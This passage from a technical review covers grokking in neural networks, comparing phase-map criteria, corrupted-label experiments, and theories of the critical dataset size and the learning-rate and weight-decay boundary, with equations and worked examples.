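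Grokking's position on the map adds little to that evidence. The three phases in which networks fit their training data differ only in the lag before generalization. The lag is short in comprehension, longer in grokking, and longer than the training budget in memorization. If it grows smoothly from one side of the map to the other, grokking has to fall between the other two, whatever its cause.

A simpler task shows the same order along a single axis, weight decay. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained over a thousand small networks, nine for each combination of settings. Each network received thirty random 0s and 1s and had to predict whether the first three contained an odd number of 1s. With too little weight decay, the networks memorized. With more, they grokked, with still more, they generalized straight away, and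 with too much, they learned nothing.

### One run with two labels

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, use the same four names with different criteria. They apply a 95% threshold to accuracy at the end of training. To separate comprehension from grokking, they check test accuracy when training accuracy reaches 95%. If it is at least 50%, the run counts as comprehension, and otherwise as grokking.

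Consider an invented run of 100,000 steps:

| Step | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 90% | 64% |
| 2,400 | 95% | 70% |
| 4,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 99% |

This training run counts as grokking under Liu and colleagues' criteria, because test accuracy passes 90% about 2,000 steps after training accuracy does, but as comprehension under Tian and colleagues' criteria, because test accuracy is already 70% when the network fits its training data.

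If higher learning rates made everything in the run happen four times as fast, the lag would shrink to 500 steps. The run would then count as comprehension under the first criteria too, even though the two accuracy curves would have the same shapes. Liu and colleagues' learning rates span a factor of 1,000, so a fixed threshold of 1,000 steps is long for some of their networks and short for others. Tian and colleagues' criteria avoid this problem but don't measure how long the delay lasts, so a network with 49% test accuracy when it fits the training data has grokked by their definition even if it generalizes a few steps later.

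Tian and colleagues used their criteria to map learning rate against weight decay for a transformer that computes $x^y$ modulo 1997. They drew a map for each of seven datasets, with $x$ and $y$ ranging up to 96 in the smallest and 1996 in the largest. As the datasets grew, memorization disappeared and comprehension took up more of the map, but no network grokked at any size. When they changed the modulus to 997, grokking appeared at the intermediate sizes. A sweep over learning rate and weight decay can therefore show no grokking, depending on the task.

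Tian and colleagues did not train networks for every cell on these maps. When two successive values of weight decay produced confusion, they marked all higher values at that learning rate as confusion. The training budget also varied between maps, from 150,000 passes through the data for the smallest dataset to 2,000 for the largest.

### How the stopping time moves the boundary

Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, measured how much time weight decay saves. Xu trained transformers on two tasks at once, addition and multiplication modulo 97, or on three, with $x^2 + y^2$ as the third. There were three runs at each weight decay, some of them up to 250,000 steps long. The table gives the step at which test accuracy on addition reached 90%:

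| Weight decay | Two tasks (mean) | Three tasks (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,900–30,500 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 25,000–27,000 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 47,800–62,300 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 69,100–90,000 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 149,200–227,500 |
| 0 | Never | Never |

At a weight decay of 0.1, a limit of 100,000 steps would classify all three runs on three tasks as memorization and put the two-task runs right at the boundary. Xu suggests a critical weight decay near 0.3, where fast grokking gives way to slow, but grokking time doesn't change abruptly there. For two tasks, weight decay multiplied by grokking time stays between about 8,100 and 9,800 as weight decay falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so halving the weight decay roughly doubles the grokking time.

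If that pattern continued, the boundary of the memorization region in a two-task sweep would fall at a weight decay of roughly 9,000 divided by the limit on training steps. Longer training would move the boundary towards zero, and only networks trained without weight decay might memorize permanently.

Stopping later can also change a run's label from grokking to memorization. Prakash and Martin trained a network on part of MNIST and a transformer on modular addition for far longer than usual. Both generalized, but their test accuracy later fell back to chance, which Prakash and Martin call anti-grokking. Such a run still counts as grokking under Liu and colleagues' criteria, which depend only on when the network first passes 90% accuracy. It counts as memorization under Tian and colleagues' criteria if training accuracy stays high, because those criteria use the final accuracy.

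The collapse does not always happen. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) trained 20 transformers on modular addition for 20,000 epochs, five at each of four weight decays between 0.1 and 2. Sixteen kept their ability to generalize, including all five at 0.1 but only three of the five at 1.0. With so few runs per setting, it is hard to say whether stronger weight decay makes the collapse more likely.

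### Corrupted labels

When every training label is correct, a network that has learned the rule gives the same answers as one that has also memorized the examples. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, distinguished the two by training networks on addition modulo 97 with random, mostly wrong labels on a share of the examples. A network can only reproduce those labels by memorizing them. They varied the data fraction, the share of corrupted labels, and the strength of weight decay or dropout.

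Without weight decay or dropout, many networks memorized the corrupted labels and still answered nearly all the test examples correctly, which Doshi and colleagues call coexistence. With some weight decay, networks memorized only part of the corrupted data or none of it. When they memorized none of it, which is called full inversion, test accuracy was higher than training accuracy. With 35% of the labels corrupted, for example, test accuracy reached 100% while training accuracy ended near 65%, because the network gave the true answers to the corrupted examples. When there was too little data or too much corruption, networks memorized all the training examples and failed to generalize.

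Full inversion doesn't fit the four phases well. Doshi and colleagues found that a network trained with weight decay or dropout first reaches high accuracy on both the training and test sets, then unlearns the corrupted examples. Under Liu and colleagues' criteria, such a run would be classified by its first stage, as comprehension or grokking. It fits none of Tian and colleagues' phases, because none combines low final training accuracy with high final test accuracy.

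Doshi and colleagues could also look for the memorization inside the network. Networks that generalize on this task have periodic weights, as in the Fourier circuit for modular addition. For each neuron, the researchers broke the weights down into frequencies with strengths $a_k$ and computed the inverse participation ratio,

$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_k a_k^4}{\left(\sum_k a_k^2\right)^2}.$$

A neuron's inverse participation ratio is 1 if the neuron uses a single frequency and $1/n$ if it spreads its weight equally over $n$ of them. In the coexistence phase, the neurons split into a high-value group and a low-value group. Removing neurons from the lowest value up reduced accuracy on the corrupted examples while test accuracy stayed high. Removing them from the highest value down had the opposite effect. This is strong evidence that the network memorizes and generalizes with different neurons.

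Networks in the same phase can also differ internally. Weight decay and dropout reach full inversion by turning memorizing neurons into generalizing ones. Batch normalization, a method that rescales each neuron's output during training, keeps the memorizing neurons but weakens their output. Both kinds of network have similar accuracy, so a phase diagram based on accuracy doesn't distinguish them.

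Two further phases appeared when regularization was very strong. With very strong dropout, networks could neither generalize nor memorize all the corrupted labels, which Doshi and colleagues call confusion. With very strong weight decay, networks ended with low accuracy on everything, which looks the same as confusion on a map of final accuracy. But the training curves showed that these networks had generalized first and then lost the ability as their weights shrank towards zero. Doshi and colleagues call this forgetting, and they saw it only with certain activation functions (such as squaring) and with optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight.

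### Weight decay and model size

Verma's main sweep, more finely spaced than most, covers 210 runs of a transformer with 0.82 million weights, at 13 values of weight decay with 10 to 30 random starts each. Almost no networks grokked at the lowest values, but roughly 90% or more did at values from 0.1 to 2.0. As weight decay rose across that range, the time to grok fell from 1,090 epochs to 83. At a weight decay of 10, the network collapsed, and all its attention heads, the parts that decide which inputs to combine, had identical patterns.

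Verma fitted a smooth curve to the share of runs that grokked and placed the lower boundary at a weight decay of 0.0158, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0109 to 0.0200. The boundary marks a change in how likely grokking is, because runs at the same setting can have different outcomes depending on how they start. In the same experiment with other architectures, the boundary was at 0.014 for Mamba, 0.037 for an LSTM (both read their input in sequence) and 0.051 for a plain fully connected network.

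A second sweep of 90 runs also varied model size, with transformers of 0.82, 19 and 85 million weights at weight decays of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0. At a weight decay of 1.0, the smallest network grokked reliably, but the largest collapsed within 3,000 epochs. Larger networks may tolerate less weight decay. However, Verma used the same learning rate for every size, which may have been too high for the largest network.

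Three values of weight decay are too few to locate the lower boundary at each size, and Verma finds no simple rule for how that boundary shifts as networks grow. A follow-up with 280 runs, covering four arithmetic operations and the two smaller sizes, estimated the boundary at 0.0077 for the smallest network and 0.0128 for the one with 19 million weights, with overlapping confidence intervals. The main sweep had given 0.0158 for the smallest network, so changing the tasks and the grid of weight decays changed the estimate by a factor of two, more than making the network 23 times larger did.

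## Why is there a critical amount of training data?

Longer training keeps moving the boundary on the weight-decay axis, so that boundary may only reflect when researchers stopped training. On the data axis, two theories predict a minimum amount of data below which a network won't learn the rule, however long it trains. In the first, a small training set doesn't contain enough information to determine the rule. In the second, it may contain enough, but memorizing so few examples takes smaller weights than computing the rule, so weight decay favours memorizing.

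### Equations from equal sums

Liu and colleagues derived the first threshold for their addition task, in which the network gives each number $i$ a position $E_i$ and the decoder sees only the total of two positions. Suppose the training set contains two sums with the same answer, $i + j = m + n$. The decoder has to give the same output for both. If it never gives the same output for two different totals, the totals must be equal:

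$$E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n.$$

When the positions are points in a plane, this equation makes the four points the corners of a parallelogram. Evenly spaced positions on a line satisfy every such equation, even after the whole line is shifted or stretched. The equations therefore always leave the shift and the scale free, and it takes $p - 2$ independent equations to fix the positions of $p$ numbers up to that shift and scale.

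The numbers 0 to 3 need two equations:

1. Training on 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 gives $E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1$, so 1 lies halfway between 0 and 2. The position of 3 is still free.
2. Adding 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 gives $E_0 + E_3 = E_1 + E_2$. Subtracting the first equation leaves $E_3 - E_2 = E_2 - E_1$, so 2 lies halfway between 1 and 3, and all four numbers are evenly spaced.
3. It follows that $E_1 + E_3 = 2E_2$, although no training example required it. If the network now learns that 1 + 3 is 4, it also gets 2 + 2 right.

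The training data must still include each answer at least once. The network could not infer 2 + 3 this way, because no other sum of these numbers equals 5.

For the numbers 0 to 9, the network needs eight equations. Ten well-chosen sums would supply them (all those that come to 9 or 10), but a random sum often adds no equation because no other training sum has the same answer. On average, 16 random sums supply about five equations, 22 supply about eight, and 28 supply nearly thirteen. Some of these equations are redundant, so the count is rough, but it puts the threshold near 22 of the 55 sums. Liu and colleagues calculated that the probability of a random training set fixing the line rises steeply around a data fraction of 0.4, which is 22 sums.

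They then trained networks and measured what share of the possible parallelograms the learned positions formed. The number of steps needed to reach 95% also changed abruptly around 0.4. For the permutation task, they observed a similar change at 0.5.

Having enough equations makes the evenly spaced line possible but doesn't guarantee it. Liu and colleagues trained networks on six sums of the numbers 0 to 3 that together imply all three equations, and some networks still ended with irregular positions. This was more common when training changed the decoder faster than the positions. The theory therefore gives a minimum amount of data, and a badly tuned network may fail even with more than that.

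### How long the line takes to form

The same equations predict how grokking time depends on the amount of data. Liu and colleagues replaced the real training process with an effective theory, a simplified model that keeps only the positions and leaves out the decoder. Its loss is the average squared error in the equations,

$$\ell = \frac{1}{NZ}\sum \left(E_i + E_j - E_m - E_n\right)^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of equations that the training set supplies and $Z = \sum_k E_k^2$ keeps the overall scale from mattering. As training lowers this loss, any departure from even spacing splits into separate patterns, and each pattern shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$ at its own rate $\lambda$. The rates are the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Two of them are always zero, for shifting and stretching. The next smallest, $\lambda_3$, belongs to the slowest pattern that has to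 disappear, so grokking time is proportional to $1/\lambda_3$.

With too few equations, $\lambda_3$ is zero and the line never forms. Above the threshold, $\lambda_3$ tends to grow with the amount of data, so even redundant examples help. With the numbers 0 to 3, for example, two equations already fix the line, but adding 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 to the training set supplies the third equation, which raises $\lambda_3$ by 45% and shortens the predicted time by about 30%.

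Trained networks needed fewer steps with larger training sets, as predicted, but the number of steps matched the predictions only roughly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the theory leaves out the decoder.

### The cost of memorizing

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from a network that can fit its training data in two ways. One circuit memorizes the examples and another computes the rule. The network gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and training lowers

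$$L = L_{\text{fit}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|^2.$$

The first term measures how far the network is from full confidence in the right answers. In the second term, $\|\theta\|$ is the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and $\alpha$ is the strength of weight decay. Even after the network gets every training example right, larger scores keep lowering the first term, but producing them takes larger weights, which raise the second. The more efficient circuit is the one that produces the same scores with a smaller norm, so training strengthens it and weakens the other.

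On this account, grokking happens when the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. The network memorizes first and later shifts its weights to the generalizing circuit. Varma and colleagues illustrated this by simulating two fixed lookup tables, one memorizing and one generalizing, whose strengths training could adjust. Test loss fell late, as in grokking. When they made the generalizing table less efficient than the memorizing one, test loss never fell, and when both were learned at the same speed, it fell without a delay.

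A memorizing circuit has to change for nearly every new training example, so the squared norm it needs to reach a given score should rise with the size of the dataset. A generalizing circuit, which computes the rule, already gets new examples right, so the squared norm it needs should stay the same. As an invented example, suppose that a generalizing circuit needs a squared norm of 900 to reach that score and a memorizing circuit needs 0.6 per example.

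| Training examples | Squared norm to memorize | Squared norm to generalize | Cheaper circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 900 | Memorizing |
| 1,500 | 900 | 900 | Neither |
| 3,000 | 1,800 | 900 | Generalizing |

The critical dataset size in this example is 1,500. Doubling the weight decay doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the penalties are still equal at 1,500.

Whether the network switches abruptly at the critical dataset size depends on how fast a circuit's output grows with its weights. Varma and colleagues analysed a model in which multiplying a circuit's weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is at least 2, using only the more efficient circuit gives the lowest loss, so the best solution jumps at the critical size, as in a first-order transition. If $\kappa$ is below 2, using both circuits gives the lowest loss, and the balance between them shifts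 smoothly as the dataset grows. Their strengths are then proportional to $P^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$, where $P$ is the norm that a circuit needs for a standard output. At $\kappa = 1.2$, for example, a circuit that needs half the norm gets eight times the strength.

### Four predictions

Varma and colleagues tested their theory mainly on addition modulo 113, with a one-layer transformer. They first measured how large a norm memorizing and generalizing each require. They isolated memorizing by training networks on random labels, which leave no rule to learn. They isolated generalizing by training on large datasets and checking that more than 95% of the size of the output came from the Fourier circuit's pattern. As the theory predicts, memorizing networks needed a larger norm to reach a given score when they had more examples, while generalizing networks needed about the same norm regardless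 of the number of examples. However, the norms varied widely between random starts, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than generalizing ones.

Their second prediction was that a network that has already generalized should go back to memorizing if its training set shrinks enough, because memorizing is more efficient below the critical size. To test this, they trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued training on only a subset of them. On small subsets, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They call this ungrokking. Networks often forget one task when they are trained on another, but these networks were trained only on pairs they had already seen.

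The theory also predicts that the size at which this happens doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some. When Varma and colleagues plotted final test accuracy against subset size, the curves for different weight decays almost coincided. They repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, and for most, the transition again didn't depend on weight decay.

Last, they looked for networks that generalize late and only partly, which they call semi-grokking. This could happen near the critical dataset size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient. They trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050, and at least six clearly ended with middling test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. One network trained on 1,532 examples reached about 55% test accuracy after 8 million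 epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100% as its parameter norm suddenly fell.

Ungrokking is the most persuasive of these results because the theory predicted this new effect in advance, including how it would depend on dataset size and weight decay. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence because the theory allows it but doesn't require it. A network could instead settle on one circuit or the other. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokking networks would have generalized fully with more training.

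These long runs also help explain why Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok within 40,000 epochs when trained on 20% of the pairs, or about 2,550 examples. Some of the networks in the semi-grokking experiment generalized from far fewer examples after millions of epochs, so the earlier networks probably just needed more training.

### Two critical sizes

The estimated critical size differs between networks that ungrok and networks that start from random weights. Ungrokked networks had a test accuracy of about 70% with roughly 800 to 1,000 examples, while a semi-grokking network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the random starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns.

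A network trained on every pair has already found an efficient generalizing circuit, and keeping one is presumably easier than finding one. In a related experiment, Varma and colleagues trained networks on small datasets, starting some with a generalizing circuit and others with random weights. Those that started with the circuit always ended with a lower training loss, so the randomly started networks had not reached the best available solution.

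Ungrokked networks also change more smoothly with dataset size than their test accuracy does. Varma and colleagues estimated how much each circuit contributed to the score of the right answer. As the dataset grew, the ratio of the generalizing contribution to the memorizing one rose steadily over six orders of magnitude. Accuracy changes sharply only because it depends on which contribution is larger. This fits the version of the theory in which the network uses both circuits, so the boundary looks more like a crossover than a first-order transition. But the estimate tends to attribute some of the memorizing circuit's contribution to the generalizing circuit.

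### Comparing the two theories

Varma and colleagues criticize the parallelogram theory for relying on an unusual task, ordinary addition, and on a network that can represent very little. They also say the theory can't explain semi-grokking. They argue that for more typical tasks, the relative efficiency of the two circuits decides the outcome.

The point about semi-grokking is only partly fair, because when there are too few equations to fix every position, they still fix some, and Liu and colleagues calculate the partial accuracy that results. But their theory does not explain why a network would stay at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalize fully from the same data.

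Ungrokking is a bigger problem for the parallelogram theory. Evenly spaced positions still satisfy all the equations from a smaller training set, so removing examples doesn't by itself explain why the network would lose them. Something else must cause the change, and in the efficiency theory it is weight decay.

Both theories could still be right, since a network needs enough data to determine the rule and enough to make the rule more efficient than memorizing. The larger requirement then sets the threshold. In the toy addition task, the equations explain the observed threshold of 0.4 without reference to weight decay. For addition modulo 113, a similar rough count suggests a few hundred random pairs would be enough to determine the structure. In ungrokking experiments, networks need more than that to stay accurate, so efficiency probably sets the threshold there.

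*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* offers an explanation based on regions of weight settings, rather than on circuits or equations between positions. Each training example constrains the weights, so adding examples can only shrink the region with a low training loss. As this region shrank in the paper's experiments, it more closely matched the region with a low loss on unseen examples, and grokking disappeared. This helps explain why plenty of data removes the delay in generalization, but it doesn't show how much data a network needs to generalize at all.

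### Grokking without weight decay

The efficiency theory relies on weight decay, but researchers have also seen grokking without it. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They consider the explanation incomplete rather than wrong, because gradient descent may also favour solutions with small weights. If this adds to the effect of weight decay, grokking should slow down as weight decay falls but could still happen without it. That fits the general pattern, but they did not measure gradient descent's effect.

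Later evidence makes this reply less convincing. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites work by Golechha, who saw grokking on images of digits and film reviews without weight decay and while the norm was increasing. If the norm grows as a network generalizes, a shift towards smaller weights can't be the whole explanation. The paper's own results suggest that the norm controls how long grokking takes in networks where it sets the scale of the output. Its influence weakens or disappears in networks with normalization layers, which cancel much of the effect of larger weights by rescaling signals.

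The causation might also run the other way. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that finding a general solution may allow a network to reduce its norm without losing accuracy. Its experiments suggest that the effective learning rate (the size of each update relative to the weights) matters more than the norm. Weight decay raises this rate by shrinking the weights, so it could speed up grokking even if efficiency played no part.

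### Wider networks need less data

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, extended the efficiency theory to networks of different sizes. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, with hidden sizes (the length of the vectors inside the network) from 32 to 64 and between 2,000 and 4,000 training examples, using 11 random starts for each combination. Networks with a hidden size of 64 reached nearly perfect test accuracy with 3,000 examples, while those with a hidden size of 32 needed 4,000. Semi-grokking occurred in a band about 1,000 examples wide below these amounts of data.

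To measure how much a network can memorize, they gave all 12,769 pairs random labels. Larger networks memorized more of them. The critical dataset size therefore falls as networks grow, while the amount they can memorize rises, and the two curves divide a map of model size against dataset size into four zones:

| Zone | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Progression | More than the network can memorize | It memorizes part of the data, then starts to generalize |
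| Ungrokking | Less than both the critical size and what the network can memorize | It memorizes and never generalizes |
| Semi-grokking | Close to the critical size | It generalizes partly |
| Grokking | Above the critical size but within what the network can memorize | It memorizes, then generalizes |

Huang and colleagues use "ungrokking" for networks that never generalized in the first place, whereas for Varma and colleagues it means losing generalization.

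The map predicts that a larger network can do worse than a smaller one. With 2,600 examples, networks with hidden sizes from 24 to 40 had zero test accuracy, while some smaller and larger networks partly generalized. The smaller ones couldn't memorize all the data, so they could reduce their loss only by learning some of the rule. With 4,000 or 5,000 examples, accuracy rose steadily with size. Huang and colleagues connect the dip at 2,600 examples to double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as models grow.

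The evidence that efficiency causes the shift in critical size is indirect. Huang and colleagues relied on test accuracy and did not measure the norm each circuit needs at each width. Wider networks may also learn the rule sooner. The networks in the semi-grokking experiment took millions of epochs near the threshold, so a difference in speed could look like a difference in critical size.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that being able to memorize the training data isn't enough to make a network grok. They trained two-layer transformers on half of all modular division pairs. Some networks could store far more than the training set contained, at an estimated 0.785 bits per weight, yet generalized without delay. These networks took less time to learn the rule than to memorize the data. Song and Ye measured memorization time on random labels and compared it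 with generalization time. Memorization time fell faster as networks grew, and grokking became consistent near the size where the two times were equal.

Across ten primes, the sizes predicted by this crossing had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the sizes at which grokking began, but they were about 48% too large. Song and Ye also fitted curves to the two times and predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. They found five exceptions at the primes 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. In these experiments, the speed of learning determines whether generalization comes late. The critical dataset size is meant to explain, separately, why a network generalizes at all.

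### Does the critical fraction fall as the task grows?

Addition modulo $M$ has $M^2$ possible input pairs. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) derives how many of these pairs a two-layer network needs. In a simplified version of training, each hidden neuron climbs an energy function whose peaks are the features it can learn. When the network trains on all the pairs, every peak is a single frequency of the kind the Fourier circuit uses. These peaks remain with high probability when it trains on a random sample of on the order of $M \log M$ pairs. If the sample is too small or too narrow, memorizing features can replace them.

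The required data fraction is then proportional to $\log M / M$, so it should fall by a factor of about 3.6 between a modulus of 23 and one of 127. Results from trained networks, averaged over 20 random starts, closely followed this curve. The parallelogram theory also supports this scaling, because a number that appears in no training example has no fixed position, and it takes about $\frac{p}{2}\log p$ random sums for all $p$ numbers to appear.

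This derivation also suggests another explanation of ungrokking, which is that removing data changes the peaks themselves. Near the boundary, both kinds of peak can exist, and the learning rate affects which one a network reaches. With a modulus of 127 and 20% of the pairs, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to general solutions, while 0.005 led to memorization. The critical size therefore depends on the optimizer's settings as well as the task.

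In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no such fall in the critical data fraction. They trained transformers on addition modulo many different primes, with 50 random starts for each combination of prime and data fraction. As an order parameter, they measured how concentrated the network's internal activity was in its five strongest directions. This measure changed more sharply as the primes grew, but the change stayed near a data fraction of 0.39 in a broad sweep and 0.42 in a finer one with primes up to 397. A smooth crossover fitted the data much worse than a true transition, though they could not tell whether the transition was first-order or continuous.

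Their limit of 40,000 steps may explain part of the disagreement. For a modulus of 113, Varma and colleagues saw full generalization from 12% of the pairs, but only after millions of epochs. So the boundary near 0.4 could be the fraction of pairs a network needs to generalize within 40,000 steps. But that wouldn't explain why the fraction is nearly the same for every prime. The two studies also used very different weight decays, 1.0 for Bi and colleagues and 0.0002 for the scaling-law experiments.

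The critical amount of data also seems to depend on the number of possible answers. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with only 11,856 weights to compute the remainder when $ab + cd$ is divided by $M$, where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are digits. Changing $M$ changes the number of possible answers but not the number of possible inputs, which is always 10,000. For $M = 7$, the network generalized in all three runs when trained on 10% of the inputs and in none when trained on 5%. For $M = 10$, it needed between 20% and 40%. With 2,000 training examples, all ten runs succeeded for $M = 8$, but only four of ten did for $M = 10$. Changing the formula to $(a+b)(c+d)$ made little difference.

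Ootani calls the critical size of Varma and colleagues the mechanistic counterpart of this threshold, but the threshold rose with $M$, which the efficiency theory can explain only with a further assumption. A label with ten possible values carries more information than one with seven, so each example should be harder to memorize. If generalizing were no harder, the critical size would fall as $M$ rises. For the theory to hold, the rule must therefore also become harder to compute, and by a larger factor. Ootani did not measure either difficulty, and each run lasted at most 1,500 epochs, so slower learning could also account for the higher threshold.

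## Can theory predict the grokking boundary?

Theories of the critical dataset size predict how much data a network needs to generalize, but not which learning rates and weight decays let it do so within a given number of steps. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for that boundary, assuming that a network keeps learning new features after it has fitted its training data. The formula gives the correct general shape, but models that never learn features produce the same shape, so the match is only weak evidence that feature learning is the cause.

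### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose a training step raises an addition network's score for the answer 5 on the pair 2 + 3. The step changes weights that the network also uses for other pairs, so their scores change too. If the score for 5 also rises on 1 + 4, the network has improved on a pair that was not used in that step.

The neural tangent kernel is a table of these side effects. For any two outputs $f_i$ and $f_j$, its entry is

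$$K_{ij} = \nabla f_i \cdot \nabla f_j,$$

where $\nabla f_i$ lists how strongly each weight affects output $i$. A large entry means that a step which changes one output also changes the other a lot.

In lazy training, a network's kernel barely changes. The network behaves like a linear model because its random starting weights fix its features, and training only adjusts how much it uses each one. In rich training, the kernel changes because the network learns new features. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a network groks when it fits the training data with its starting features and only later finds better ones. Pracher and colleagues try to explain what drives that switch and how long it takes.

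For modular addition, the table of correct answers is a sum of waves, one for each frequency, like the waves in the Fourier circuit. The strength $\Lambda$ of a wave in the kernel measures how easily a training step can move the network's outputs along that wave. Pracher and colleagues follow one of these waves through training.

### How leftover error builds features

The derivation is for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases, trained with squared error and weight decay. Let $y$ be the size of the wave in the targets, and let $\hat\lambda$ be the strength of weight decay relative to the coefficient on the squared error.

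1. Weight decay leaves some error after fitting. The data pull the output towards $y$ and weight decay pulls it towards zero, so it settles short of $y$. The missing share is $2\hat\lambda/(\Lambda + 2\hat\lambda)$, which is largest for waves that are weak in the kernel. Training accuracy can still be perfect, because the right answer only needs the highest score.
2. The error strengthens the wave. While the output falls short, training keeps changing the weights to raise it, and these changes also increase $\Lambda$. The increase is the missing amount times a constant $a$.
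3. Weight decay weakens the wave at a rate of $2\hat\lambda\Lambda$, since it shrinks all the weights.
4. The network generalizes when $\Lambda$ passes a threshold $\Lambda_g$.

The second and third steps combine into one equation:

$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt} = 2\hat\lambda\left(\frac{ay}{\Lambda + 2\hat\lambda} - \Lambda\right).$$

As an example, take $ay = 1$ and $\hat\lambda = 0.15$. At a strength of 0.25, the first term in the brackets is 1.82 and the second is 0.25, so the wave grows. Growth stops when the two terms are equal, at

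$$\Lambda_* = -\hat\lambda + \sqrt{\hat\lambda^2 + ay} = -0.15 + \sqrt{1.0225} \approx 0.86.$$

By then, the missing share of the output has fallen from 55% to 26%. A wave that is absent from the right answers has $y = 0$, so nothing strengthens it and it fades.

Test accuracy can jump even though $\Lambda$ grows smoothly. Each unseen example switches from wrong to right at a particular strength, so accuracy rises suddenly if most of them switch at similar strengths.

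The derivation approximates the waves as independent and assumes that the error adjusts much faster than the kernel. It also assumes that $a$ is positive and roughly constant, which doesn't follow from the network's design.

### The predicted map

Both terms in the equation carry the factor $\hat\lambda$, so everything after fitting happens at a speed set by weight decay. Progress after $s$ updates depends on the slow time

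$$\tau = \eta\lambda s,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Halving either setting doubles the number of updates needed. Xu's transformers in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* roughly followed this pattern for weight decay.

If training stops after $T$ updates, only networks that have had enough slow time generalize. Starting from a strength of $\Lambda_0$, the lowest learning rate that works is

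$$\eta_*(\lambda) = \frac{1}{2\lambda T}\int_{\Lambda_0}^{\Lambda_g} \frac{\Lambda + 2\hat\lambda}{ay - \Lambda^2 - 2\hat\lambda\Lambda}\,d\Lambda.$$

When weight decay is weak, the integral hardly depends on it, so the critical learning rate is inversely proportional to weight decay. It is also inversely proportional to $T$.

Strong weight decay sets a different kind of limit. The level at which the wave stops growing falls as weight decay rises, and once it is below $\Lambda_g$, the network never generalizes however long it trains. The cutoff is at

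$$\hat\lambda = \frac{ay - \Lambda_g^2}{2\Lambda_g}.$$

For example, with $ay = 1$ and a threshold of 0.8, the cutoff is a weight decay of 0.225. At a weight decay of 0.15, the wave can grow past the threshold to 0.86, but at 0.3 it levels off at 0.74. Just below the cutoff, the wave nearly stops growing before it reaches the threshold, so the critical learning rate rises steeply.

The theory adds two outer limits. Even stronger weight decay prevents the network from fitting its training data, and a learning rate that is too high makes training unstable.

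### A map of 7,560 networks

To test the predictions, Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 networks with 256 hidden units on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 weight decays. Each network was trained for 24,000 updates. They also trained 1,890 small transformers for 60,000 updates each, on a grid of 42 learning rates and 45 weight decays. The transformers have biases, attention and normalization, all of which break the theory's assumptions.

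They sorted the runs by whether training and test accuracy ended above 90%. Networks with high training accuracy but low test accuracy count as memorizing, and those with both high count as grokking. Unlike the four phases of Liu and colleagues, this scheme does not separate prompt generalization from grokking. Two further classes cover networks that fitted the training data but later stopped fitting it, and networks that never fitted it.

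Both maps have the predicted layout, with memorization at low settings, then a band of grokking, then failure. A curve of the form $\eta = A/\lambda$ fits the weak-decay part of the boundary well. The fitted values of $A$ correspond to a total slow time of about 2.6 for the small networks and 1.0 for the transformers.

In the first map, for example, a network with a learning rate of 2.36 and a weight decay of 0.000118 reached 90% test accuracy at update 8,300, after a slow time of 2.3. Another, with a learning rate of 0.87 and a weight decay of 0.000033, was still memorizing when training ended, but its slow time had reached only 0.69. If it needs as much slow time as the first network, it would generalize near update 81,000. Among the networks that grokked, the number of updates before test accuracy began to rise was also inversely proportional to $\eta\lambda$, as predicted.

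The formula matches the boundary's slope less well. If the critical learning rate were exactly inversely proportional to weight decay, the boundary would have a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope for the small networks was −1.17, while the full formula gave −0.90 after fitting. A tenfold increase in weight decay therefore lowers the critical learning rate by a factor of about 15 in the experiments but only 8 on the fitted curve.

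Refitting can't remove this mismatch. The integral in the formula grows with weight decay, so the predicted slope is always shallower than −1 if $\Lambda_0$, $\Lambda_g$ and $ay$ are the same across the map. The measured slope is steeper, which suggests that at least one of these quantities changes with weight decay, or that the single wave omits something important.

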